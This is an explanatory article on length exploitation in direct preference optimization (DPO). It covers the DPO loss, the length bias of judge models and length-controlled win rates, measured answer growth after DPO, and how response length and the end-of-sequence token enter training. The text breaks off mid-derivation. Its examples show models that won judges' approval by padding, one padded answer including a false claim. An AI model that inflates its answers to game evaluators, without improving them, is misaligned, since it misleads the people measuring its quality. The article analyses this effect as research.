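# Length exploitation in direct preference optimization, and the length-corrected variants

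## What are direct preference optimization and length exploitation?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train chat models on human judgements. In RLHF, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers as people would, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Models trained with DPO often write longer answers than those in their training data. Some of the extra length is useful, but when it raises a model's score without improving the answers, it is usually called length exploitation.

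### Preference pairs

Language models write in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling program picks one and adds it to the text. The response ends when the program picks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, unless it reaches a hard length limit first. Response length therefore depends largely on the probability of the EOS token at each step, which training can change.

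DPO normally starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. The next stage uses preference pairs, each containing a prompt, x, a response that an annotator chose, y_w, and one that the annotator rejected, y_l. For the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", the chosen response might be "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water", and the rejected one "Until it is done." The label records which response the annotator chose, but not why. The annotator may have liked the specific time, the tip about cold water, or just the fuller answer.

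The datasets Rafailov and colleagues used included 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two machine-written responses and a human preference between them. Another dataset pairs competing summaries of Reddit posts. Preferences can also come from a model. For some experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones as the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data.

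### From choices to the DPO loss

To learn from such labels, a training method needs some account of how choices arise. DPO takes over the one that RLHF uses, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward r and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

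If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If one reward is higher by 1, that response wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities, and the whole derivation depends on this property.

Real choices fit this model imperfectly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and to annotators who want different things. Nothing in the formula ties r to quality, which matters more for length. If annotators lean towards longer answers, the reward that best fits their choices will rise with length.

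RLHF then looks for the model that solves

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The KL divergence is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over responses generated by the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The KL term is included because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that drifts far from that text can get high scores for poor answers. The term also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

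This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π* is optimal, we can put the reward and the KL term under a single average and divide by −β. We then need to minimize the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

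The best policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with high reward, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. If one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of about 1.5 at β = 0.5 and about 7.4 at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward:

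r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other it drops out. Put the policy in training where π* stands, ask which parameters make the annotators' choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ) ]

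The ratio inside each logarithm is the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The logarithm of this ratio is called the log-ratio. A response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio, so it is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write that response, and negative when it is less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

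Before training, the policy and reference model are the same, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the log-probability of the chosen response has risen from −40 to −38 and that of the rejected one has fallen from −30 to −33. The log-ratios are then 2 and −3. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one, but this does not affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference model. Each training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with a weight of σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start and falls below 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs with a large margin have little further influence.

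The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum, with one term per token. A longer response adds more terms, which is how length affects the loss.

β does a double job. In the RLHF objective it is the price of moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss it fixes how large a log-ratio the policy needs for a given margin: a margin of 2 takes a gap of 4 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.5, and a gap of 20 at β = 0.1. Smaller values thus allow, and in practice produce, more change. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that answers grew longer on average as β went down.

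β constrains the policy less than it appears to. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi specify more precisely that the constraint holds at the optimal solution but does not act on the policy during training. The DPO loss contains log-ratios for the responses in the dataset and no term for responses the policy generates itself. A policy can therefore fit its preference pairs well and still produce answers of a length not found in any pair.

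### When longer is exploitation

Length exploitation means gaining reward or win rate by writing more, without a matching gain in quality. A model can write longer answers without exploiting length. For example, if it starts showing the steps of a calculation that it used to leave out, its answers are longer but also better.

Park and colleagues give an example of both cases. A user who has couches and beds to move asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul, a rental truck. The SFT model replies "No." Their model trained with a length penalty replies in two sentences that the renter needs a driver's licence and at least 2.5 years of driving experience. The extra words give the information the user wanted, if the 2.5-year rule is real, which the example does not establish. The plain DPO model takes more than a hundred words. It suggests trying a gas station or an auto parts store, mentions a driver's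 manual for about $60, and ends on plastic packaging and the environment, without saying who may drive the truck. Park and colleagues picked such cases because the penalized model's answer beat the dataset's preferred answer and the SFT and DPO answers did not, so the cases illustrate the difference but don't show how common it is.

The padding in that exchange did not help the DPO model, but in an example from Rafailov and colleagues, the longer answer won. Asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement, their DPO model wrote a long paragraph that called African Americans the dominant racial group in the United States at the time. It then offered to write the essay, listed possible topics, and began offering again until it hit the maximum length. The dataset's preferred answer briefly asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked the DPO answer as more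 helpful and cited its more detailed information. The verdict is defensible because the short answer had no content, but some of the detail GPT-4 credited was false.

### How judges score chat models

Open-ended questions have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers use another language model for much of the comparison. This judge model receives a prompt and two answers in random order, one from the model being tested and one from a fixed baseline, and picks the better answer. The tested model's win rate is the percentage of prompts on which its answer is picked, so 50% means it is level with the baseline.

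Language models used as judges agree with people fairly well on single comparisons but still favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from their DPO model with summaries from a model trained by PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also told that a good summary is concise, so the wording changed which model appeared better. They noted that, with the first wording, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Yet under either wording, GPT-4 agreed with individual raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another (67 to 70%, against 65%). A judge can therefore be as reliable as a person on individual pairs and still bias the average over hundreds of them.

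The clearest measurement comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions whose 2024 version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) changed only a line in the baseline model's prompt and compared the new answers with its ordinary ones. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The same model produced both sets of answers, so style alone can move a raw win rate by about forty points. These figures come from one judge in early 2024, and other judges may favor long answers more or less strongly.

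Dubois and colleagues proposed the length-controlled win rate as a remedy. It estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the verdicts that the judge has already given:

P(model wins) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

The model term represents how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term represents how hard each prompt is. The length term is a coefficient, fitted separately for each model, times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by the standard deviation of such differences. Because tanh flattens out, very large differences count for little more than large ones. After the fit, the length term is set to zero, and the resulting probability of winning is averaged over all prompts.

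On the same test of prompts, the range narrowed from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Rankings also changed. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while a system built on a DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers were over a quarter longer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this gain is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and surface features may also sway Arena voters.

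The adjusted score is an estimate and can be too high or too low. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only strong ones of about the baseline's length. The raw score was 3.7%, but an early version of the adjusted measure gave 25.9%. A safeguard in the regression brought this down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The regression also does not distinguish between the reasons longer answers win. If they win because they contain more of what the user needed, setting the length term to zero removes credit for that content as well as for padding. In the prompt test, the concise answers still scored eight points below the ordinary ones after adjustment, which could reflect either leftover bias or information missing from the short answers.

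## How much longer do models write after DPO?

In 2024, Park and colleagues published the first study of length exploitation in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues had used: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and the summaries of Reddit posts known as TL;DR. For each dataset, they ran supervised fine-tuning and then DPO with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts.

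Human annotators in both datasets slightly prefer longer responses. In HH, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%. In TL;DR, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of about 8%. Both gaps are small compared with the standard deviation in length, which is about 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR.

The models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the datasets. This ratio is approximate because Park and colleagues show the averages for each β only in charts. A doubled average would be around 75 tokens for TL;DR summaries, more than two and a half standard deviations above the average chosen summary, so few summaries in the training data can have been that long. In HH, where lengths vary much more, a doubled average is only about one standard deviation above the chosen average. The models' averages might have been somewhat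 higher if generation had not stopped at 512 tokens.

### Smaller β, longer answers

Smaller values of β were associated with longer answers on both datasets. But a policy can move far from the reference model without writing more. Some of Park and colleagues' models, trained with a length penalty at low β, had a higher KL divergence than the ordinary β = 0.5 models but wrote answers of about the same average length. Across all their runs, KL divergence and length were only weakly correlated.

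A developer could keep answers shorter by raising β, but a high β limits every kind of change, including the useful ones. The penalized models just mentioned had clearly higher win rates than the β = 0.5 models they matched in length. Developers who tune β for quality may also end up with a low value. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β could improve the length-controlled win rate of a lightly tuned Mistral model, and they tried only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when tuning DPO.

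### Most of the growth comes early

Park and colleagues also sampled answers during one HH run at β = 0.1, which lasted two epochs (passes through the training data). Within the first tenth of an epoch, the answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared each answer with the dataset's preferred one, and the win rate peaked at that same point. Length and KL divergence kept rising afterward.

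The model learned to write at nearly double the length within a tenth of an epoch. That is only about 130 steps, given about 170,000 pairs in HH and 128 pairs per step. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was still rising at that point and didn't reach its full value until step 150.

Rafailov and colleagues had already found that DPO reached its best performance on HH within a few hundred steps. Park and colleagues think this happens because the model quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rewards, and then fails to learn the subtler features that make an answer good. A second run with a length penalty is consistent with this explanation, since its answers hardly grew and its win rate improved throughout training. But this is only one pair of runs, and a win rate based on 256 comparisons has a 90% confidence interval of about ±5 percentage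 points, so the exact position of the peak is unclear. Some of the early gain may also have been real improvement.

Whichever explanation is right, early stopping would not have solved the problem. When the win rate peaked in this run, the model was already writing almost twice as much as before.

### Growth depends on the starting point

Answers grew by only 9%, rather than doubling, in Park and colleagues' follow-up experiment. They trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model of nearly the same size as Pythia, on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 prompts with responses from various language models and scores from GPT-4. With β again at 0.1, the average answer on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, grew from 252 to 276 (probably in tokens). The average quality score rose from 5.92 to 6.48 out of 10.

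Meng and colleagues published a wider comparison, also in 2024, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the two "Base" set-ups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on example conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. In the two "Instruct" set-ups, they started from chat models that Mistral and Meta had already tuned extensively, and used on-policy preference pairs. They measured answer length on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problem-solving prompts.

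| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, before → after DPO (characters) | Change | Arena-Hard, before → after DPO (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 → 1,477 | +62% | 521 → 628 | +21% |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 → 1,585 | +46% | 437 → 563 | +29% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 → 1,808 | +8% | 486 → 518 | +7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 → 1,883 | −2% | 596 → 528 | −11% |

Meng and colleagues give no units for the lengths in this table, so the units here are inferred. The AlpacaEval lengths appear to be in characters. Mistral-Base averages 1,477 after DPO, and one of its AlpacaEval answers, which their paper prints in full, has roughly 1,600 characters but fewer than 400 tokens. The Arena-Hard lengths appear to be in tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 580 tokens per answer for Llama-3-Instruct on the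 same benchmark, close to the 596 in the table. Since the units differ, only the percentages can be compared across the two benchmarks.

Both Base models wrote much more after DPO. Mistral-Instruct wrote slightly more, and Llama-3-Instruct wrote slightly less. Llama-3-Instruct's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 25.3% to 37.9%, so DPO can raise a win rate substantially without making answers longer.

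### Why did some models grow and others not?

One likely reason is that the Instruct models' answers had less room to get longer. Llama-3-Instruct's answers averaged 1,920 characters before DPO, more than either Base model's did after it. Meng and colleagues note that the released Instruct models, which they call SFT models for simplicity, may have been through a full round of RLHF. If so, any lengthening from preference training may have happened before the first measurement. The Base models had no preference training before DPO.

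The training pairs differed too. For the Base models, the chosen response was the one GPT-4 had scored highest out of four, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. For the Instruct models, PairRM ranked on-policy responses. Huang and colleagues measured the pairs in both Llama-3 set-ups. In the Base set-up, chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, a difference of 14%. In the Instruct set-up, chosen responses were slightly shorter, at 357 tokens against 366. The model's answers likewise got longer in the Base set-up and shorter in the Instruct set-up. The Mistral models roughly follow this pattern. Meng and colleagues describe a strong length bias in the Mistral-Base pairs and comparable lengths in the Mistral-Instruct pairs, although Mistral-Instruct's answers still grew by 8%.

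The starting model and the preference pairs changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much each mattered. The value of β may also have differed, since Meng and colleagues tuned the settings of each method.

One experiment kept Llama-3-Instruct as the starting model but rescored its responses with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM, and repeated DPO on the new pairs. Answers then averaged 2,000 characters, 4% more than before DPO, whereas with PairRM they had shrunk by 2%. The choice of labels can therefore determine whether the same model writes more or less after DPO. But the two versions differ by only about 6%, far less than the 46% growth in Llama-3-Base's answers, so the starting model probably matters too.

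The length gap in the training pairs is also a poor guide to how much longer a model's answers will become. In HH, where the gap was 5%, answers became about twice as long. In UltraFeedback, where the gap was 14%, they grew by 9% for Phi-2 and 46% for Llama-3-Base. These experiments used different models and test prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of the gap. They do show that a model trained with DPO does not just copy the average length of the chosen responses.

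### Measurements from 2026

Few recent papers report answer lengths before and after DPO. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026), which describes building a Russian-language model for a company's internal use, gives the clearest figures for a newer model. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, and then ran DPO. On a Russian version of Arena-Hard, average answer length rose from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens during DPO, and the win rate rose from 74.9% to 85.1%. The paper describes the length as having nearly doubled, but the increase during DPO was 49%. "Nearly doubled" better fits the increase from the original Qwen3-8B, whose answers averaged 1,116 tokens before the team's fine-tuning.

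Qwen3-8B was already a capable chat model, yet DPO lengthened its answers about as much as those of Llama-3-Base, which complicates the idea that DPO does not lengthen the answers of well-tuned models. The additional fine-tuning before DPO may have mattered, because it had already made the answers longer and changed the model that DPO started from, but Tsymboi and colleagues attribute the longer answers to a reward model that scored verbose answers higher.

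On a benchmark built from the company's own requests, the same DPO model's answers grew by only 25%, from 308 to 384 tokens. More than half of those requests are classification tasks, which leave little room for extra text. How much a model's answers grow therefore depends partly on the tasks used to test it. In the 2024 results, growth for Mistral-Base also varied by benchmark, at 62% on AlpacaEval 2 and 21% on Arena-Hard.

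Huang and colleagues obtained a different result with the older Llama-3 models. On Arena-Hard, answers became shorter after DPO, falling from 1,254 to 921 tokens for the Base model and from 580 to 533 for the Instruct model. The Instruct result agrees with the 2024 one, but in 2024 the Base model's answers became longer. The measurements already differed before DPO, since Meng and colleagues had measured only 437 tokens for the same fine-tuned Base model, about a third as many. Different generation settings could explain this gap, for instance if the model often failed to stop in one test but not in the other. DPO might then shorten the average by teaching the model to end its answers. Neither group tested this explanation, but even the direction of the change may depend on how researchers generate the answers.

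DPO also lengthened short answers about images. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) studies a model that both interprets and generates images. After DPO on image-understanding preferences, its answers averaged 34.9 words, against 32.7 in the comparison (p < 0.001). Longer answers also tended to score higher on the study's main measure, which rewards complete factual content, so part of the gain in score may come from length. However, the same DPO model was the most accurate on a separate test with short answers, where writing more should not help.

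None of these measurements covers DPO on a model larger than about 8 billion parameters. Tsymboi and colleagues built a 32-billion-parameter version, but they trained it with reinforcement learning after their smaller DPO models had become too wordy. Park and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know how length exploitation changes with model size, and the later experiments do not settle the question.

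## How does response length enter the DPO loss?

The DPO loss has no term for length, but length affects it through the implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens. The reward therefore depends on how many tokens a response has as well as on how much training has changed the probability of each one. The effect has no general direction, although several papers on DPO say that summing over tokens favours long answers and a 2026 textbook says that it penalizes them.

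### One term per token

Written out token by token, the sum is

implicit reward of y = β · Σ_t log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is the tokens before it. The prompt contributes no terms, but the EOS token normally contributes one. For instance, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts the "response terminator" along with the other response tokens.

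If a response has n tokens and its average per-token log-ratio is m, its implicit reward is β · n · m. The margin between the chosen response (w) and the rejected one (l) is then

margin = β · (n_w · m_w − n_l · m_l)

A little algebra splits this exactly into two parts:

margin = β · n_avg · (m_w − m_l) + β · (n_w − n_l) · m_avg

where n_avg is the average of the two lengths and m_avg the average of m_w and m_l. The first part is what DPO is meant to produce, a difference between the chosen and rejected tokens. Length still scales it. Suppose the average chosen token has a log-ratio 0.01 higher than the average rejected one, and β is 0.1. Two responses of 50 tokens then have a margin of 0.05, and two responses of 1,000 tokens have a margin of 1. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives this growth with the number of tokens as a reason for averaging the log-ratios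 instead of summing them.

The second part of the margin is nonzero whenever the two responses differ in length and training has, on average, raised or lowered the log-probabilities of their tokens, even if the change is the same for chosen and rejected tokens.

### A margin from length alone

Take a pair in which the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of every token in both responses to 0.01, which makes each token about 1% more likely than under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are

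chosen: 0.1 × 300 × 0.01 = 0.3

rejected: 0.1 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.2

The margin is 0.1, so the policy's implicit rewards predict that an annotator would prefer the chosen response 52.5% of the time, even though the policy has learned nothing that distinguishes the two texts. If the annotator had chosen the shorter response, the margin would be −0.1 and the predicted probability would be 47.5%.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, describe this as overestimating the reward when the chosen response is much longer and underestimating it when the chosen response is shorter. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) says more broadly that the log-ratio tends to increase with length. Both descriptions fit the example only because its log-ratios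 are positive. If every token had a log-ratio of −0.01, the rewards would be −0.3 and −0.2, and the longer chosen response would have a reward 0.1 lower than the rejected one.

The average can be negative even when training works as intended. Suppose the log-ratio has risen to 0.01 for each chosen token and fallen to −0.02 for each rejected token. The margin is 0.7 with 300 chosen and 200 rejected tokens, and 0.8 with 200 chosen and 300 rejected tokens. The pair with the shorter chosen response has the larger margin because each rejected token adds more to the margin than each chosen token.

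### Do summed scores penalize long answers?

In the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) claims the opposite, that the raw sum in standard DPO implicitly penalizes verbosity because the model must assign a high probability to every token in the chosen response. The argument starts from a true premise. A log-probability is never above zero, so each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

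But DPO's reward is a log-ratio, and the reference model's log-probability falls with length too. In the 300-token and 200-token example, suppose the reference model gives each token a log-probability of −1.00 on average and the policy gives it −0.99:

| Response | Policy's log-probability | Reference model's log-probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | −297 | −300 | +3 | 0.3 |
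| 200 tokens | −198 | −200 | +2 | 0.2 |

The longer response has a much lower log-probability but still gets the higher reward. In Roitman's worked example, the chosen answer also has a lower log-probability than the rejected one (−15.3 against −12.8) but a higher implicit reward (0.08 against −0.03).

This also happens in trained models. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

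Even using raw log-probabilities as rewards would not necessarily make answers shorter, because the label determines which response should score higher. Meng and colleagues point out that a longer chosen response then starts at a disadvantage, and training has to inflate its probability to compensate. When they stopped averaging log-probabilities over tokens in SimPO, their method without a reference model, it became biased towards longer and worse text. In DPO, every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so a longer chosen response has no such initial disadvantage.

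### When training lowers both responses

Both log-ratios can be negative in practice. The loss depends only on the difference between them, so training can reduce it while making the chosen response less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected one by 10, the margin still rises by 0.5 at β = 0.1.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the log-probabilities of preferred responses while the loss steadily decreases. DPO starts from the reference model, so a chosen response that has become less likely since the start of training has a negative log-ratio. If the pair's margin is positive, the rejected response's log-ratio is even lower. In the 300/200 example, log-ratios of −5 and −10 would average about −0.017 and −0.05 per token, and the length difference would contribute about −0.33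 to the margin.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report displacement, a tendency for the probabilities of both responses to fall towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found it on a test set, where the average log-likelihoods of both the chosen and the rejected responses were lower after DPO. Because these are averages, some pairs may still have positive log-ratios.

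Displacement does not depend on length. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports severe cases after training on one prompt with single-token responses. *DPO-Shift* points to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, which makes it hard to lower the probability of one without lowering the other. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the chosen response and another with a similar meaning more likely, made the rejected response less likely, and hardly affected an unrelated one. The paper suggests that such effects between responses across a larger dataset could be one cause of displacement.

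If displacement is common, the length term in the margin often works against long chosen responses, contrary to the usual account. The model won't necessarily write less, though. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so whatever the two responses in a pair lose goes to other responses, which could be longer or shorter than either. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the probability shifts towards responses unlike those in the dataset. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred one.

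### What the gradient does with a long response

The margin describes the state of the policy at one moment. To see how training changes the policy, we need the gradient, the direction in which each step moves the model's parameters. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities drop out when we differentiate. The result for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(−margin) · [ Σ_t ∇ log π(w_t) − Σ_t ∇ log π(l_t) ]

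where w_t and l_t are the chosen and rejected tokens, each in its own context. Training moves against this gradient, so chosen tokens go up and rejected ones go down, and the coefficient β · σ(−margin) has the same size for all of them.

Length has two opposing effects here. A 300-token chosen response contributes 300 upward terms, while a 200-token one contributes 200. But if the extra length has already given the pair a positive margin, the weight σ(−margin) is smaller. In the original example, the weight is 0.475 when the longer response is chosen and 0.525 when the shorter one is. The table shows the weight multiplied by the number of chosen tokens, for the original log-ratio of 0.01 per token and for a log-ratio of 0.1.

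| Log-ratio per token | Chosen / rejected tokens | Margin | Weight | Chosen tokens × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 / 200 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 200 / 300 | −0.1 | 0.525 | 105 |
| 0.10 | 300 / 200 | 1.0 | 0.269 | 81 |
| 0.10 | 200 / 300 | −1.0 | 0.731 | 146 |

Early in training, the number of tokens matters more than the weight. At the first step every weight is 0.5, so the pairs differ only in token count. In this example, the two effects balance at a log-ratio of about 0.04 per token, and above that the pair with the shorter chosen response has the larger product. When the log-ratios are negative, the two effects reinforce each other, because the longer chosen response has both more terms and a larger weight.

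These products are only a rough guide to the size of an update, because the gradients of different tokens can point in different directions and partly cancel. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty also add very little, even when there are many of them.

A longer chosen response has more terms in the gradient, as Lu and colleagues say, but their own formula contradicts their claim that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient and so make verbosity worse. The formula weights each pair by σ(−margin), which falls as the margin rises, so an overestimated reward reduces the pair's influence. Huang and colleagues make the argument more loosely, saying that long responses receive more gradient updates than short ones, but each pair takes part in the same number of updates, and the long response only has more terms in each. Raheja and Pochhi conclude from the same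 formula that the gradient encourages verbosity when the chosen responses are systematically longer. That is plausible, but the formula alone does not establish it, because raising the probability of one long text does not necessarily raise the probability of long texts in general.

The weight can even remove a margin that comes only from length. Suppose two annotators disagree about the pair in the example, so it appears twice in the data with opposite labels. The copy that labels the long response as preferred raises that response's log-probability with a weight of 0.475, and the other copy lowers it with a weight of 0.525. Together, they lower the long response's log-probability and raise the short one's until the margin returns to zero, so summing over tokens gives the longer response no lasting advantage for this pair.

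### How training changes where a response stops

For answers to grow, the EOS token must become less likely at points where the model used to stop. To see how a preference pair affects this, we can separate two decisions that the model makes at each step: whether to stop, and which token to write if it does not. Let e_t be the probability of the EOS token at step t, and q_t the probability of the token that was actually written, given that the response goes on. For a response whose n-th token is EOS,

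log π(y|x) = Σ_{t<n} [ log(1 − e_t) + log q_t ] + log e_n

Raising a response's log-probability therefore tends to lower the EOS probability at every step before the response ends and raise it at the end. Lowering the log-probability has the reverse effect.

Raising the log-probability of an ordinary token lowers the EOS logit (the raw score for EOS before scores are converted to probabilities) in proportion to e_t, the probability the model gives EOS at that position. In the middle of a sentence, e_t is close to zero, so the logit barely changes. At the end of a sentence, where the response could reasonably have stopped, the decrease may be substantial. Raising the log-probability of the final EOS token increases its logit in proportion to 1 − e_n, which is large unless the model was already nearly certain to stop there.

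In the pair about boiling an egg, the rejected answer was "Until it is done." Training lowers the probability of the EOS token after "done", so a model that has written those words becomes more likely to continue. The chosen answer was "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water". It could have stopped after "minutes", but training lowers the EOS probability there too, and raises it only at the later stopping point, after "water".

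Swapping the labels does not exactly reverse the effect on length. Training would then raise the EOS probability after "done" and after "minutes", which favours a short answer, but lower it after "water". Training always pushes down the probability of stopping where the rejected response ends, even if the annotator rejected that response for being too long. If the chosen response ends similarly, for example with the same closing phrase, the two changes to the final EOS probability can largely cancel.

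Small changes in the EOS probability can have a large effect on length. Suppose a model stops at the end of each sentence with a probability of 0.2, so its answers average five sentences. If that probability falls to 0.1, they average ten. Answers could therefore double in length without much change in how the model writes each sentence.

This mechanism might also explain how answers become longer than those in the training data. The pairs contain examples of stopping too early and, at the ends of the chosen responses, of stopping at the right point. If the model writes more than nearly every chosen response, few or no training examples have raised the EOS probability at that length. This is a conjecture, since the model might still generalize correctly from shorter responses.

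*TD-DPO* (2026) provides some direct evidence that DPO weakens the stopping signal in models for dialogue about clinical autism interventions. The experiment gave each model a test prompt with its complete reference answer, then measured the EOS probability at the end of the answer and at each step as the model continued with its most likely token. After the reference answer ended, the DPO model's EOS probability was consistently lower than the SFT model's, and in more cases it never rose above 0.5. The paper's modified form of DPO brought the values most of the way back to the SFT level.

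The measurement confirms the last step of the route, that a DPO model can become less likely to stop where a good answer ends. It does not show that short rejected answers were the cause, and it comes from a single specialized field. A direct test would be to train the same model once on pairs with short rejected answers and once on pairs with long ones, then compare the EOS probabilities at the same points.

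*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) presents a training method meant to control the length of image captions through the EOS token alone. The method uses no preference labels and lowers the probability of the EOS token at the end of each caption the model generates. The paper predicts longer text but leaves what the model will add as an open empirical question. The same question arises for DPO. A lower EOS probability makes the model continue, but whether it adds useful detail or padding depends on what else it has learned.

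### A proof that DPO is sensitive to length

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer what they describe as the first theoretical proof that DPO is sensitive to length. It is the basis for LD-DPO, their method of discounting the extra tokens of the longer response. They treat the DPO loss as a function of two probabilities, π(y_w|x) and π(y_l|x), and differentiate it with respect to each. The ratio of the two derivatives, ignoring their signs, is

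|∂L/∂π(y_w|x)| / |∂L/∂π(y_l|x)| = π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x)

The DPO loss is more sensitive to whichever response has the lower probability. A longer response usually has a much lower probability, because that probability is a product of more factors below one. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the chosen response is longer, DPO mainly raises its probability, and the model learns to write long answers. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly trains the model to avoid it, which in their view does not teach the model to prefer the shorter one. Together, the two cases would make answers longer.

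The derivatives are correct, but they do not describe the training step. An optimizer changes the model's parameters, not the probability of a response directly. By the chain rule, a parameter's effect on a probability equals that probability times its effect on the log-probability. The small probability that made the derivative large therefore cancels:

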